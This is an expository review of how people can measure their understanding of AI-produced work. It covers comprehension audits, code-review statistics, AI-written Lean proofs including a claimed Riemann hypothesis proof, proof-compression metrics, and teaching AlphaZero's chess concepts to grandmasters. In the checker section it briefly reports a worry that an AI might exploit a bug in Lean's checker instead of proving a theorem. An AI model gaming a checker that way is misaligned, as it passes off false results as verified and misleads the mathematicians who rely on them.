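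A team passes if, for every question about an important aspect, at least one member can answer adequately. It gets a conditional pass, with a deadline for improvement, if its gap in understanding is in a less important area or arose because someone left. It fails if it lacks significant understanding of something important.

When a team fails an audit, it must stop developing the contribution, and the company must pause all releases, including internal ones, of systems that depend on it. An executive becomes responsible for fixing the problem, and the pause ends when the auditors confirm that the team has fixed it. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases. Teams can appeal, and Bodkin and colleagues want companies to keep audit results out of performance reviews so that people have less reason to hide what they don't know.

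Two fictional cases illustrate the grading. In one, a team has built a program that runs many training experiments and automatically promotes the best result for other teams to use. The team lead explains the design well. When an auditor asks what happens to an experiment that stops early, the lead says the program excludes it. But the program actually fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished experiment could win. Nobody in the room knows whether this has happened, and the team fails. Only the follow-up question exposed the gap, which is a reason to prefer a conversation to a fixed questionnaire.

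In the other case, an engineer saw a strange result, ran the test again and reported the second run. She can list three possible causes and explain why she did not investigate further, but she admits to an auditor that she can't justify excluding the first run. The team passes, because Bodkin and colleagues treat this as poor scientific judgment by someone who understands her work. Distinguishing judgment from understanding is useful, since otherwise every mistake would count as a failure of understanding. But this case is hard to classify, because Heidari and Mohseni's definition of understanding includes the ability to reject a result when warranted, and it isn't clear that this engineer knew whether to reject hers.

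### How many audits are enough?

Auditors can't examine everything, so they need to know how many contributions to sample. Suppose that a share *p* of all contributions would fail an audit. If an auditor picks one at random, the chance that it passes is 1 − *p*. If she picks *n* independently, the chance that they all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

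An auditor needs far fewer audits to detect a widespread loss of understanding than to detect rare gaps. If the failure rate is 25 per cent, the chance that 17 audits all pass is 0.75¹⁷, or about 0.0075, so she has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If the failure rate is 5 per cent, she needs 90 audits for the same chance, because 0.95⁹⁰ is about 0.0099.

The formula does not include the total number of contributions, so if AI multiplies a company's output by ten and the share that would fail stays the same, 17 audits work as well as before. This is the main attraction of sampling when people cannot read everything AI produces.

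The formula gives the chance of catching a problem, not its size. If 17 audits find no failures, an auditor can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 16 per cent, so nearly one contribution in six might still have nobody who understands it.

The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every failure they meet. If they recognise only 60 per cent, a true failure rate of 25 per cent looks like 15 per cent, and they need 29 audits instead of 17. The calculation further assumes that failures are independent. If most come from one team, auditors may sample other teams and find few, so they need to spread the audits across the company.

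Comprehension audits are still a proposal. Bodkin and colleagues report no real-world use of them and describe the grading rules as immature. They propose a first pilot of at least 22 audits, enough for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one failure if the failure rate is 10 per cent. The pilot would take two full-time auditors about three months, or roughly 1,000 hours in total, and the company's staff about 150 hours. The auditors would grade separately, and one criterion for success would be that they agree at least 90 per cent of the time.

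Agreement would not establish that the grades are right. As Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge, if the auditors found no gaps, either the staff understood their work or the audit could not detect that they didn't. Including some people who are known not to understand the work would reduce this uncertainty. A pilot could ask a few engineers from other teams to study a contribution for an hour and then pose as its authors. If the auditors passed them, a pass would be weak evidence of understanding. The code that participants had never seen gave Oertel and colleagues a comparison of this kind.

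### Can review comments stand in for understanding?

Each audit takes around 45 hours of auditors' time. The number of review comments per thousand lines of code could be a quicker indicator, because it might indicate how closely people are reading. Programmers usually submit a change to shared software as a "pull request", which colleagues can read and comment on before anyone accepts it. Reviewers have to understand a change to comment on it usefully, and research from before AI coding agents found that software had fewer defects after release when more people took part in reviews.

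Bodkin and colleagues collected these figures for 2,135 open-source projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. They separately analysed 42 accounts that submit huge numbers of changes. The last two rows of the table follow from their published monthly totals.

| | January–March 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
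|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted changes that another person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by more than half, which Bodkin and colleagues read as a sign of declining attention. The fall also appears among projects active throughout, so new projects do not explain it. But much of the fall comes from changes getting longer. Reviewers wrote about a quarter fewer comments on each change than in 2024, while the average change without detected AI use grew by about 65 per cent. They wrote almost the same number of comments on a change whether or not it showed signs of AI use.

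Whether this means that people understand less depends on what the extra lines contain. Reviewers are probably missing more of the new logic if that is what was added, but they may have lost little by skipping routine tests or automatically generated files, which the researchers also counted.

The share of changes that anyone reviewed is also hard to interpret. In June 2026 it was eight percentage points lower for changes with detected AI use, but the difference disappears when the researchers weight projects by their number of regular contributors. The lower rate seems to come mainly from a few projects with very many changes. For the 42 high-volume accounts, the review rate fell from about half to 20 per cent, but in projects active throughout the period it fell from 49 per cent in early 2024 to 44 per cent in June 2026.

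The two columns for June 2026 are also hard to compare because some of the code in the "no AI detected" column must be AI-written. The researchers could detect AI use only from traces such as an automatic signature in the code's history. They found such traces in 17 per cent of changes submitted in the second quarter of 2026, and they treat this as a minimum.

Bodkin and colleagues would use these figures only to decide where to look. They note that stable figures don't show good comprehension (in their fictional case of the experiment-running program, a colleague had reviewed every change) and that falling ones don't prove a loss. They also propose tracking how specifically people instruct AI agents, how often they question what the agents do, how long they spend inspecting the output, and how much they revise the documentation. Most of these measures require access to private records, and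 most have not been piloted. The obvious check would be whether they predict who fails an audit.

### From individuals to a community

Even if a test measures each person's understanding well, the average score doesn't show how much a community understands collectively. For example, if a project has ten important aspects and each member of a five-person team can explain four of them, the average score is 40 per cent. If all five know the same four aspects, nobody can explain the other six, but if their knowledge is spread evenly, two people can explain each aspect.

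A better score is coverage, the share of important aspects that at least one person can explain. It is 40 per cent for the first team and 100 per cent for the second. Tavantzis and colleagues, who reviewed 76 articles and discussions by software practitioners, similarly describe a team's understanding as the knowledge available somewhere in the team. One person's ignorance need not be a problem if a colleague has the missing knowledge and people know whom to ask. The rule for passing a comprehension audit also requires only one person per aspect.

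One person may leave, however, so it makes sense to report how many aspects at least two people can explain. In the evenly divided team, anyone could resign without leaving a gap. If a team wants to keep building on an expert's work after she leaves, Bodkin and colleagues would give it about two months to re-establish its understanding of an important system. The team can do this only if it still has something to learn from, such as good records or a colleague who knows part of the system.

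Coverage can still be misleading if nobody can connect the parts. One member might know how the program scores experiments and another how it promotes them, while neither realises that an unfinished experiment could win. Examiners would have to include questions that require several people's knowledge and let the group answer them together.

They would also have to check what people mean when they say a colleague understands something. Barrett and colleagues ask decision-makers to label each part of their understanding as either "direct grasp", which they can defend themselves, or "warranted deference", where they have good reasons to trust someone else's grasp. An examiner could follow each case of deference until she reached someone with direct grasp. If the biologist defers to the statistician, and the statistician defers to an AI system that nobody can question, the community should not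 count as understanding that part. Asking the group whether somebody understands it would not be enough, because people readily mistake other people's knowledge for their own.

For a whole field, examiners could draw a random sample of verified findings and look for people who can explain, defend and contest each one. The share of findings that have such people would estimate how much of the field's output is understood. If that share were 60 per cent in a sample of 100, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 60 to 50 per cent, examiners would need nearly 400 findings in each year compared. If each examination took as long as an audit in the proposed pilot, each year's sample would need about ten people working full-time. A large field could staff this, although it would have to take those experts away from research.

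The harder problem is finding the right people to examine. A company knows who approved a piece of work, but the one person who understands a finding might be a doctoral student in another country. Examiners need only one convincing explanation to count a finding as understood, but if they don't get one, they may have asked the wrong people. The number of findings counted as understood would therefore be a minimum, and examiners could compare it from year to year only if they searched equally hard each time.

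## How much AI-written mathematics has been checked but not understood?

Mathematics is the easiest field in which to look for findings that people have verified but do not understand. Biologists can argue for years about whether an experiment confirms a finding, but mathematicians have much less to argue about once a proof is written in Lean, which lets a computer check it. Determining who can explain a finding is harder than determining whether it has been verified.

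### Checking without explaining

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to a finite list of configurations, and published their proof the following year. A computer checked the configurations, because no person could have done it by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that accepting the theorem brought an empirical element into mathematics, because readers had to believe that a machine had run correctly, much as they would believe a report of an experiment.

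*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes how later work met this objection. Four mathematicians found a simpler computer proof in 1997, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a general-purpose proof checker could verify, so people no longer had to trust a program written for this one problem. But checking every case gives no general reason why four colours are enough, so Gonthier's work made the theorem more certain but not much better understood.

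In 1994, William Thurston replied to two colleagues who had proposed labelling speculative results so that nobody would mistake them for proved theorems. He argued that the real product of mathematicians' work is human understanding, and that formal checking is not the main reason mathematics is reliable. He measured success by whether mathematicians' work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math". By that measure, establishing that a theorem is true without explaining why is only part of a mathematician's job.

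Even before AI, people did not understand all of mathematics. The proof of the classification of the finite simple groups, which are the basic building blocks of symmetry, is spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors. Mathematicians announced it as complete in 1983, but one case stayed open until 2004, and Fukui notes that no referee ever read the whole proof. In November 2026 the startup Axiom Math used AI to formalize it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the company found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. The specialists had apparently understood their own parts well despite these errors. The baseline for AI-written mathematics is therefore a literature that perhaps nobody could explain in full, although nearly every part had someone who could explain it.

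### Tao's stages

*Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) divides problem-solving into stages. Tao begins with the goal of solving as many open problems as possible, and adds a condition each time he sees how someone could meet the goal without helping mathematics. Proof generation alone produces many wrong proofs, so the next stage is verification. A verified proof may still be incomprehensible, so somebody has to write a clear exposition. Other mathematicians then have to digest the result, accept it and use it in their own work. In the last stage, canonicalization, they restate the result in its natural generality, replace its first proof with the right one, and put it in the textbooks. Tao considers this stage the slowest and the most valuable.

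AI has sped up generating and verifying proofs, but Tao thinks its record on exposition is mixed. AI-written proofs often explain trivial steps at length and the new idea too briefly. He also sees a risk in too much polish. Human authors usually leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. When a text presents easy and hard steps equally smoothly, it can be hard to learn from even though it is easy to read.

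Acceptance depends on other people's attention, so authors and their tools cannot speed it up by themselves. If AI keeps accelerating the early stages, Tao expects "proof indigestion", in which proofs pile up faster than people can verify them, write them up, referee them or work them into a theory. His rule of thumb is that authors should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would consider a proof incomplete if no human could explain it, even if it had been formally verified.

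In an essay dated 18 August 2026, Tao warned that a major result might soon have a verified proof that nobody understood well enough to explain.

### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that its model had written on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) summarised the release four days later. OpenAI said the model had fully solved about 234 of the problems (63 per cent) and solved special cases of about 100 more (27 per cent). The model had attempted about 4,000 problems in all.

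Leech and colleagues report that 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean proof. They give this figure in a summary organised by problem, and 42 per cent of the 372 problems is about 156. The same percentage of the manuscripts would be 303. Quanta Magazine reports that "about a third" of the results have formal proofs, which would be about 124 of the 372. The sources may have counted partial formalizations differently. Another count puts the total number of results at 377 rather than 372.

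By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider this normal at the frontier of mathematics. The error rate would be low if readers had examined everything, but they can't have done so in four days. Some results also depend on others in the same release. For example, a 62-page paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions, but it relies on two other new papers that nobody had confirmed at the time. Anyone counting carefully would not treat that result as verified until those two papers were.

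Tao argues that authors help others digest a proof by describing their insights and false starts. OpenAI published its prompts and a compressed summary of the model's attempts for only ten proofs. For the other 362 problems, readers have the finished arguments but no account of how the model reached them.

In *After the heroes*, Neal McBurnett writes that he downloaded every Lean proof in the release and checked that each was internally consistent, but did not understand any of them (McBurnett, 2026).

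### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function encodes the positions of the prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about the inputs at which this function equals zero. It states that all of these zeros, apart from a known family of exceptions, lie on the line in the complex plane where the real part is ½. If this is true, the number of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

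One of the October papers, which was 199 pages long, had proved a weaker form of the hypothesis: no zero has a real part above 7/8. An expert in number theory posted a digest of that result and others within two days. Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. He also proved the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13.

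Alpöge published a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Reading the Lean code at one line a second without a break would take about 200 days. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the files contain around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Alpöge said he did not publish a paper because he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the argument and thought it wrong to post a huge document nobody could read.

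In his note, Alpöge put the length of a written version at more than 250,000 pages, and news reports repeated the number. He soon apologised and said it had been a joke that he expected mathematicians to recognise, as the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026). The correction does not affect the Lean proof, but for several days people used the page count to judge how far the proof was from human understanding.

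Volunteers certified the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks, which follow criteria that Kevin Buzzard had published eight days before the announcement:

- **The statement is right.** Alpöge used the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which experts had vetted.
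- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof.
- **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's and found them identical.
- **The proof is valid.** Lean's own checker accepted it, and so did several others that different people had written in different programming languages.

The proof is correct, but the certificate doesn't show why the theorem holds. Buzzard said a few days later, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted by McBurnett).

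### What Lean does not settle

Someone still has to decide whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. Suppose the Lean theorem had covered only zeros whose real part is greater than 1. The zeta function has no such zeros, so the theorem would have been easy to prove but worthless, and Lean would still have accepted the proof.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines the statements clause by clause. The line about the zeta function comes from Mathlib, but those about Dirichlet L-functions were new in Alpöge's release, and fewer people had studied them. In two of the L-function lines, a strict inequality excludes inputs whose real part is exactly 0. Some Dirichlet L-functions have zeros there, so replacing "greater than" with "at least" would make the statements false. A specialist can read about twenty lines this closely, and they are the only part of the proof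 that people had to understand to verify it.

Checking the statements is a larger job for the October release, where each formalized result has its own. When Leech and colleagues wrote their summary, nobody had confirmed that these statements matched the original problems. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Torres, 2026) reports Buzzard's 12 November observation that nobody had yet run the recommended tests on many of the results. Until someone confirms the statements and runs the tests, the 156 or so problems with complete Lean proofs are an upper limit on the number Lean has verified.

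A Lean proof may also differ from the paper that comes with it. Torres summarises a study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen of an earlier OpenAI result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The study showed that the result's Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof. A reader could therefore learn the written argument thoroughly and wrongly cite the Lean proof as evidence that it is correct. An examiner measuring understanding would have to establish whether the argument people can explain is the one that was checked.

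Finally, the checker could have a bug. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that discoveries of bugs in Lean's checker and others spiked briefly in 2026 because AI models had become good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, although Breitner has not seen one try without being told to. He wrote a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. This checker was among those that accepted Alpöge's proof, so a bug is now a very unlikely explanation for the result.

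### Who can explain the proof?

Mathematicians know roughly how the argument goes. It comes from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler version of the problem. That method uses polynomials with a zero repeated many times at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this repetition. Maier reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of imitating the repetition through a very long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another.

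Bartosz Naskręcki's online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, summarises the argument in three steps. First, an arithmetic estimate limits how large a certain sum over primes can get on long stretches of numbers. Second, a zero to the right of the critical line would break that limit, so there are none. Third, the zeta function's symmetry rules out zeros to the left. Specialists understand the last two steps well, and almost all the difficulty is in the arithmetic estimate.

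Most of the written accounts so far leave some steps unproved. Rubinstein's 265-page working guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, derives the hypothesis from one main inequality. It reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses and proves none of them outright. McBurnett lists a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola, who states which steps he takes on trust. On 2 December, Holtz (2026) gave a much shorter derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, but she does not derive the arithmetic bound it depends on.

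The exception is Liu's *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which runs to more than 550 pages. Liu tries to prove everything from the existing literature, without relying on the Lean code. If specialists confirm this account, they will have a complete argument that a person can read. They have to check it separately because the Lean certificate covers Alpöge's code, not Liu's text.

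On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a shortened version of the proof, about 300,000 lines long, with a reading guide, and a compact edition of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein's checks of the compact edition finished without errors the next day. Liu and Holtz both built on Sernau's version, so shortening the proof has already helped people write about it. A short proof can still be hard to learn, however.

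All of this happened within two weeks. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and mathematicians accepted it only after several teams had written long accounts that checked and completed his arguments. Nobody could explain all of the Riemann proof in its first two weeks, but it is too early to conclude that people cannot understand it.

A proof by a human author is not necessarily in better condition. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the same hypothesis without AI. Vakil had planned to wait another year before posting it. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems. McBurnett describes how about ninety people and their coding agents then formalized the draft and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed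 that the argument rests on a step equivalent to the hypothesis, so it assumes what it sets out to prove. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Masullo himself considers the manuscript far from ready. People can read the draft, but it has not established the theorem, so it counts as neither verified nor understood.

### The understood share and the backlog

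The gap that Heidari and Mohseni suggest tracking, between a field's verified findings and its understood ones, has a simple form as a share or as a count. If *V* is the number of verified findings and *U* is the number of those that are also understood, then

understood share = *U* / *V*, and backlog = *V* − *U*.

Suppose a field starts with 1,000 verified findings, of which people understand 900. AI then doubles the number of new verified findings every year, from 200 in the first year to 1,600 in the fourth. People come to understand 100 more findings each year and forget none.

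| Year | Verified in total | Understood in total | Understood share | Backlog | Years to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 100 | 1 |
| 1 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 83% | 200 | 2 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 1,100 | 69% | 500 | 5 |
| 3 | 2,400 | 1,200 | 50% | 1,200 | 12 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 1,300 | 33% | 2,700 | 27 |

The last column is calculated as if verification stopped and people only caught up. The totals don't show how fast things are changing. In the fourth year alone, people digest one finding for every 16 that are verified.

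Doubling the rate of digestion from the start would raise the number of findings people understand after four years from 1,300 to 1,700, but the share understood would still have fallen to 43 per cent. No fixed rate of digestion can keep up with verification that keeps doubling, so the share recovers only if digestion accelerates or verification slows. AI may well accelerate digestion, since mathematicians used it to draft several of the accounts of the Riemann proof.

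The share of checked findings that people understand depends heavily on what counts as one finding. Suppose specialists could explain 50 of the October solutions that have complete Lean proofs. If all of these solutions, about 156, pass the remaining checks, the understood share is 32 per cent. Dividing the same 50 by all 372 problems or all 722 manuscripts would give 13 or 7 per cent, but would wrongly include results that nobody has formally verified. Alpöge's proof could count as one finding or as 819,000 lemmas. Counting by problem seems best, because people usually want to understand the answer to a question and not every lemma behind it.

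However, a count by problem gives the Riemann hypothesis the same weight as a minor conjecture. A field could keep a high share of explained results by explaining hundreds of easy ones and none of the few important ones. It could also have a large backlog that hardly matters, if most of those results don't need explaining. Reporting the share separately for the most important results would address both problems, provided that mathematicians agree on the list before they know which results people have explained.

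Nobody can yet fill in these formulas for the mathematics that AI has produced. The October release gives an approximate upper limit for the formally verified findings, but no published summary includes the number of them that a person can explain.

### What would count as understanding a proof?

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading it, doubting it, simplifying it, teaching it and using it. Formal checking has replaced much of that process as a source of trust. But those activities are still good evidence of understanding, and most of them leave countable traces.

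Lectures are the quickest to appear. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne discuss the Riemann proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The attendance shows that people want to understand the proof, but judging whether the speaker understands it requires hearing him answer questions. Those questions would have to cover the arithmetic estimate, because an expert could explain the rest of the argument well without being able to defend that part. Tao's talk rule would therefore work better as an oral examination in which other specialists choose the questions.

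Independent expositions are stronger evidence of understanding if they are complete, because a writer who has to fill every gap finds out what she does not know. Perelman's proof received such expositions. AI has made them less informative. Rubinstein wrote his guide with Claude, Codex and Gemini, and Claude drafted Adriazola's account. Both authors disclose this and say what they leave unproved. But a less careful author could now publish a complete and readable account of a proof without understanding it, so the text alone no longer shows that a person understands the proof, and someone would have to ask the author to explain it.

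Reuse shows that an idea is useful beyond the problem it was developed for. Within ten days of Alpöge's announcement, Axiom Math had extended his method to whole families of number systems, assuming that three published theorems are correct. In the October release, four other papers cite the result about zeros above 7/8. Both examples are impressive, but AI systems may have done most of the reuse. Reuse is evidence of human understanding only if it comes from people who can say which idea they borrowed and why it applies to their problem.

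Journal publication is weaker evidence than any of these. Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, another famous problem in number theory, appeared in a refereed journal in 2021, nine years after he posted it. Two leading mathematicians had already reported a gap they thought no small change could repair, and Fukui notes that the wider community has still not accepted the proof.

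A reasonable rule would count a proof as understood when at least two people who did not produce it can each explain every essential step and answer other specialists' questions about it without an AI's help. For very large proofs, a group could qualify if its members can together explain all the steps and how they fit together. As of early December 2026, the Riemann proof has been verified but is not yet understood by this rule. That could change quickly if specialists confirm Liu's account and can defend its arithmetic.

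A yes-or-no rule also leaves out partial progress. Torres reports that on 20 November Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results from most to least digested: a result on fluid flow that had a readable proof, a related result whose proof was readable but incomplete, and the Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean. A field could rate results on a similar scale every few months and record how long each one takes to move up.

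Public records of these results mostly track verification. Naskręcki's atlas marks which parts of the Riemann proof a machine has checked, and a dashboard on the same site lists who ran each check. Tao points to the Palomar registry, which collects formalized proofs. The website that tracks Paul Erdős's open problems comes closer to recording human judgment. Tao reports that it holds dozens of AI-generated proofs, and that for many of them no expert has yet volunteered to check the argument and vouch for it. Several people who submitted these proofs said they were not qualified to do so themselves. A registry of understanding could start from the same kind of list and add, for each result, who can explain it and when someone last asked them to.

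## Can people learn what an AI has found?

The colouring theorem went ten years without a proof that a person could follow, but the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture had a good explanation almost at once. A backlog of unexplained results is less worrying if people can learn them later, so it would help to know how learnable each one is. Some researchers try to estimate this from the structure of a proof. Others teach people what a machine has found and test whether they can use it. How long people took to explain earlier results is also evidence.

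### Measuring the proof itself

*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) measures how efficiently AI systems organise their Lean proofs. People who write in Lean usually type short commands called tactics instead of spelling out every step. Lean expands these into a proof term, the full derivation that its checker inspects. A proof term is a tree in which each step rests on the smaller proofs beneath it, and its size is the number of steps.

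Authors usually build a proof from intermediate claims. For example, to show that *a* ≤ *c* + 1 when *a* ≤ *b* and *b* ≤ *c*, one can first prove that *a* ≤ *c* and then use it. Logicians call this use of an intermediate claim a cut. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen showed that standard logical systems can do without cuts, because one can copy the proof of each claim into every place that relies on it. The resulting cut-free proof can be far longer. The logician George Boolos described an inference whose proof takes a few pages with intermediate claims but would not fit in the physical universe without them.

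Every proof has a cut-free form, so Aryal can compare a proof with another version of itself instead of with one written in somebody else's style. Suppose a cut-free form has 100 steps, and 36 of them are three copies of the same 12-step argument that some number is positive. An author who proves the claim once and names it needs 12 steps for the argument, one to introduce the name and one for each use, or 16 in total. The proof shrinks to 80 steps. If a 10-step argument also appears three times, naming it saves another 16 steps and leaves 64.

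Each name shortens the proof by a fifth, so an author who introduces only the first has taken half of the available opportunity. Aryal's measure, realized compression, gives the same answer:

log₂(*S*/*A*) ÷ log₂(*S*/*G*) = log₂(100/80) ÷ log₂(100/64) = 50%.

Here *S* is the size of the cut-free form, *A* is the smallest size that any selection of the author's own claims gives, and *G* is the size after a program has named every repeated piece worth naming. For a whole library, Aryal adds the logarithms on each side before dividing. By this standard, an intermediate claim that the author uses only once is not worth naming, because it makes the proof two steps longer.

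Aryal compiled 96 randomly chosen projects from OpenAI's October release and compared them with Mathlib, which people wrote and polished over several years. He also included two research efforts in which people formalized a particular result, because Mathlib's reviewers tidy proofs in a way most researchers don't.

| | Mathlib | Human research projects | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realized compression | 73% | 61% | 31% |
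| Realized compression, proofs without automation | 86% | 82% | 55% |
| Proofs made longer by their intermediate claims | 13% | 26% | 40% |

The second row matters because some tactics run an automatic procedure and write its long, repetitive output into the proof term, and no author could have named the repeated pieces. Leaving out proofs that use such tactics reduces the gap but does not eliminate it.

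The percentages make the difference look larger than it is. Naming things shortened the OpenAI model's proofs by about as much, on average, as it shortened Mathlib's, but the model's proofs contained about three times as much repetition to remove. Aryal's averages imply that dropping the needless claims and naming the repeated pieces would shorten OpenAI's proofs by about 10 per cent and Mathlib's by about 2 per cent. Making a proof a tenth shorter is unlikely to help a mathematician who cannot follow it.

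Several of Aryal's first impressions did not survive his controls:

- OpenAI's proofs are longer than Mathlib's, with a median of 27 steps against 18.5, but mostly because they call more automation. The human research projects have a median of 29.
- OpenAI's proofs seemed to offer slightly more scope for savings among their authors' own claims, but this difference disappeared in proofs without automation.
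- A simple language model trained on Mathlib found OpenAI's code much more surprising than Mathlib's own, but 76 per cent of the gap came from the names of lemmas and other objects, not from the reasoning.
- With 67 projects, OpenAI's model appeared to get more use out of its lemmas than Mathlib's authors did. With 94, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Aryal also checked his program against theorems that its output had to satisfy. One of them at first appeared to fail for more than half of the Mathlib proofs he could test it on, which led him to find two errors in the program. Few proposed indicators of understanding can be checked this strictly, but the check confirms only that the program measures structure correctly, not that structure indicates understanding.

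### Is a compact proof a clear one?

Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, argues that size is at least part of what makes a proof comprehensible. In his 1980s doctoral thesis on what it means to understand a program, he rewrote programs in terms of patterns a programmer would already know. He proposes measuring a proof's size relative to a shared library of definitions and theorems, so that a step such as "this is a group" adds almost nothing to the total. He notes that elegance and abstraction often make a proof smaller too.

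This is plausible for the toy proof. A reader who meets the same 12-step argument three times has to check that it is the same each time, and naming the argument would save her the trouble. But the inequality example shows that a shorter proof isn't always clearer. Stating *a* ≤ *c* first makes that proof longer, but many readers would still prefer it because it tells them where the argument is going. Mathlib's contributors seem to agree, since they use 74 per cent of their intermediate claims exactly once.

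Compression can also be low in a proof that nobody needs to read. One of the least compressed proofs in Mathlib is a routine calculation of the determinant of a particular matrix. Its cut-free form has 561,653 steps, which naming repeated pieces could reduce to 21,052. Aryal's program, however, counts two pieces as repeats only if they are identical. Mathematicians more often notice that several different arguments are cases of one general lemma, and the program doesn't measure that.

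Any one structural measure can be misleading on its own. Among the AI-written collections Aryal studied, the proofs of a sphere-packing theorem had the mix of steps closest to that of human code, but they realized the least compression, at 14 per cent.

Some gains in clarity also come from finding a different argument. Leng's few pages rest on a different idea from the 200-terabyte colouring proof, so no rearrangement of that proof would have produced them. Aryal says his figures measure properties of the derivations, not their worth, and he did not test any readers. Someone could do so by giving mathematicians either an original proof or a compressed version, then asking them to find planted errors and apply the argument to a new problem. Until then, realized compression is best used to find proofs that need editing.

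### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess allows a more direct test, because researchers can check whether a player finds a good move. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas in the program that people did not have, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

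AlphaZero explores many lines of play from a position and selects one. The researchers compared the network's internal activity along the selected line with its activity along worse lines. They looked for simple patterns that were consistently stronger or consistently weaker in the selected line, and treated each one as a candidate concept.

Most candidates were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. For each concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving it, trained that version on some of those positions, and kept the concept only if the training improved its choices in the others. The search for a suitable earlier version alone eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The researchers then removed 27 per cent of the remainder because patterns from human games described them just as well as patterns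 from AlphaZero's games did, which left fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates.

One surviving concept involves an odd bishop move. The grandmaster who saw the position put the bishop on a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moves it to a square where a black pawn can attack it, then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. This apparently wasteful detour draws the pawn forward, which weakens Black's king. Several moves later, that weakness lets White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position.

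Each grandmaster attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and then attempted new ones, without being told what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score on the puzzles rose from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but results this uneven imply a standard error across concepts of at least 0.3. The gain is still unlikely to be luck alone, but it is less certain than the published standard error implies.

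It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's strange solutions may have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general. The researchers controlled for this with the AI student, which learned less from randomly chosen AlphaZero positions than from examples of the concept, but they ran no such comparison with people. A second group of grandmasters who studied random positions would have shown how much of the improvement came from the concepts.

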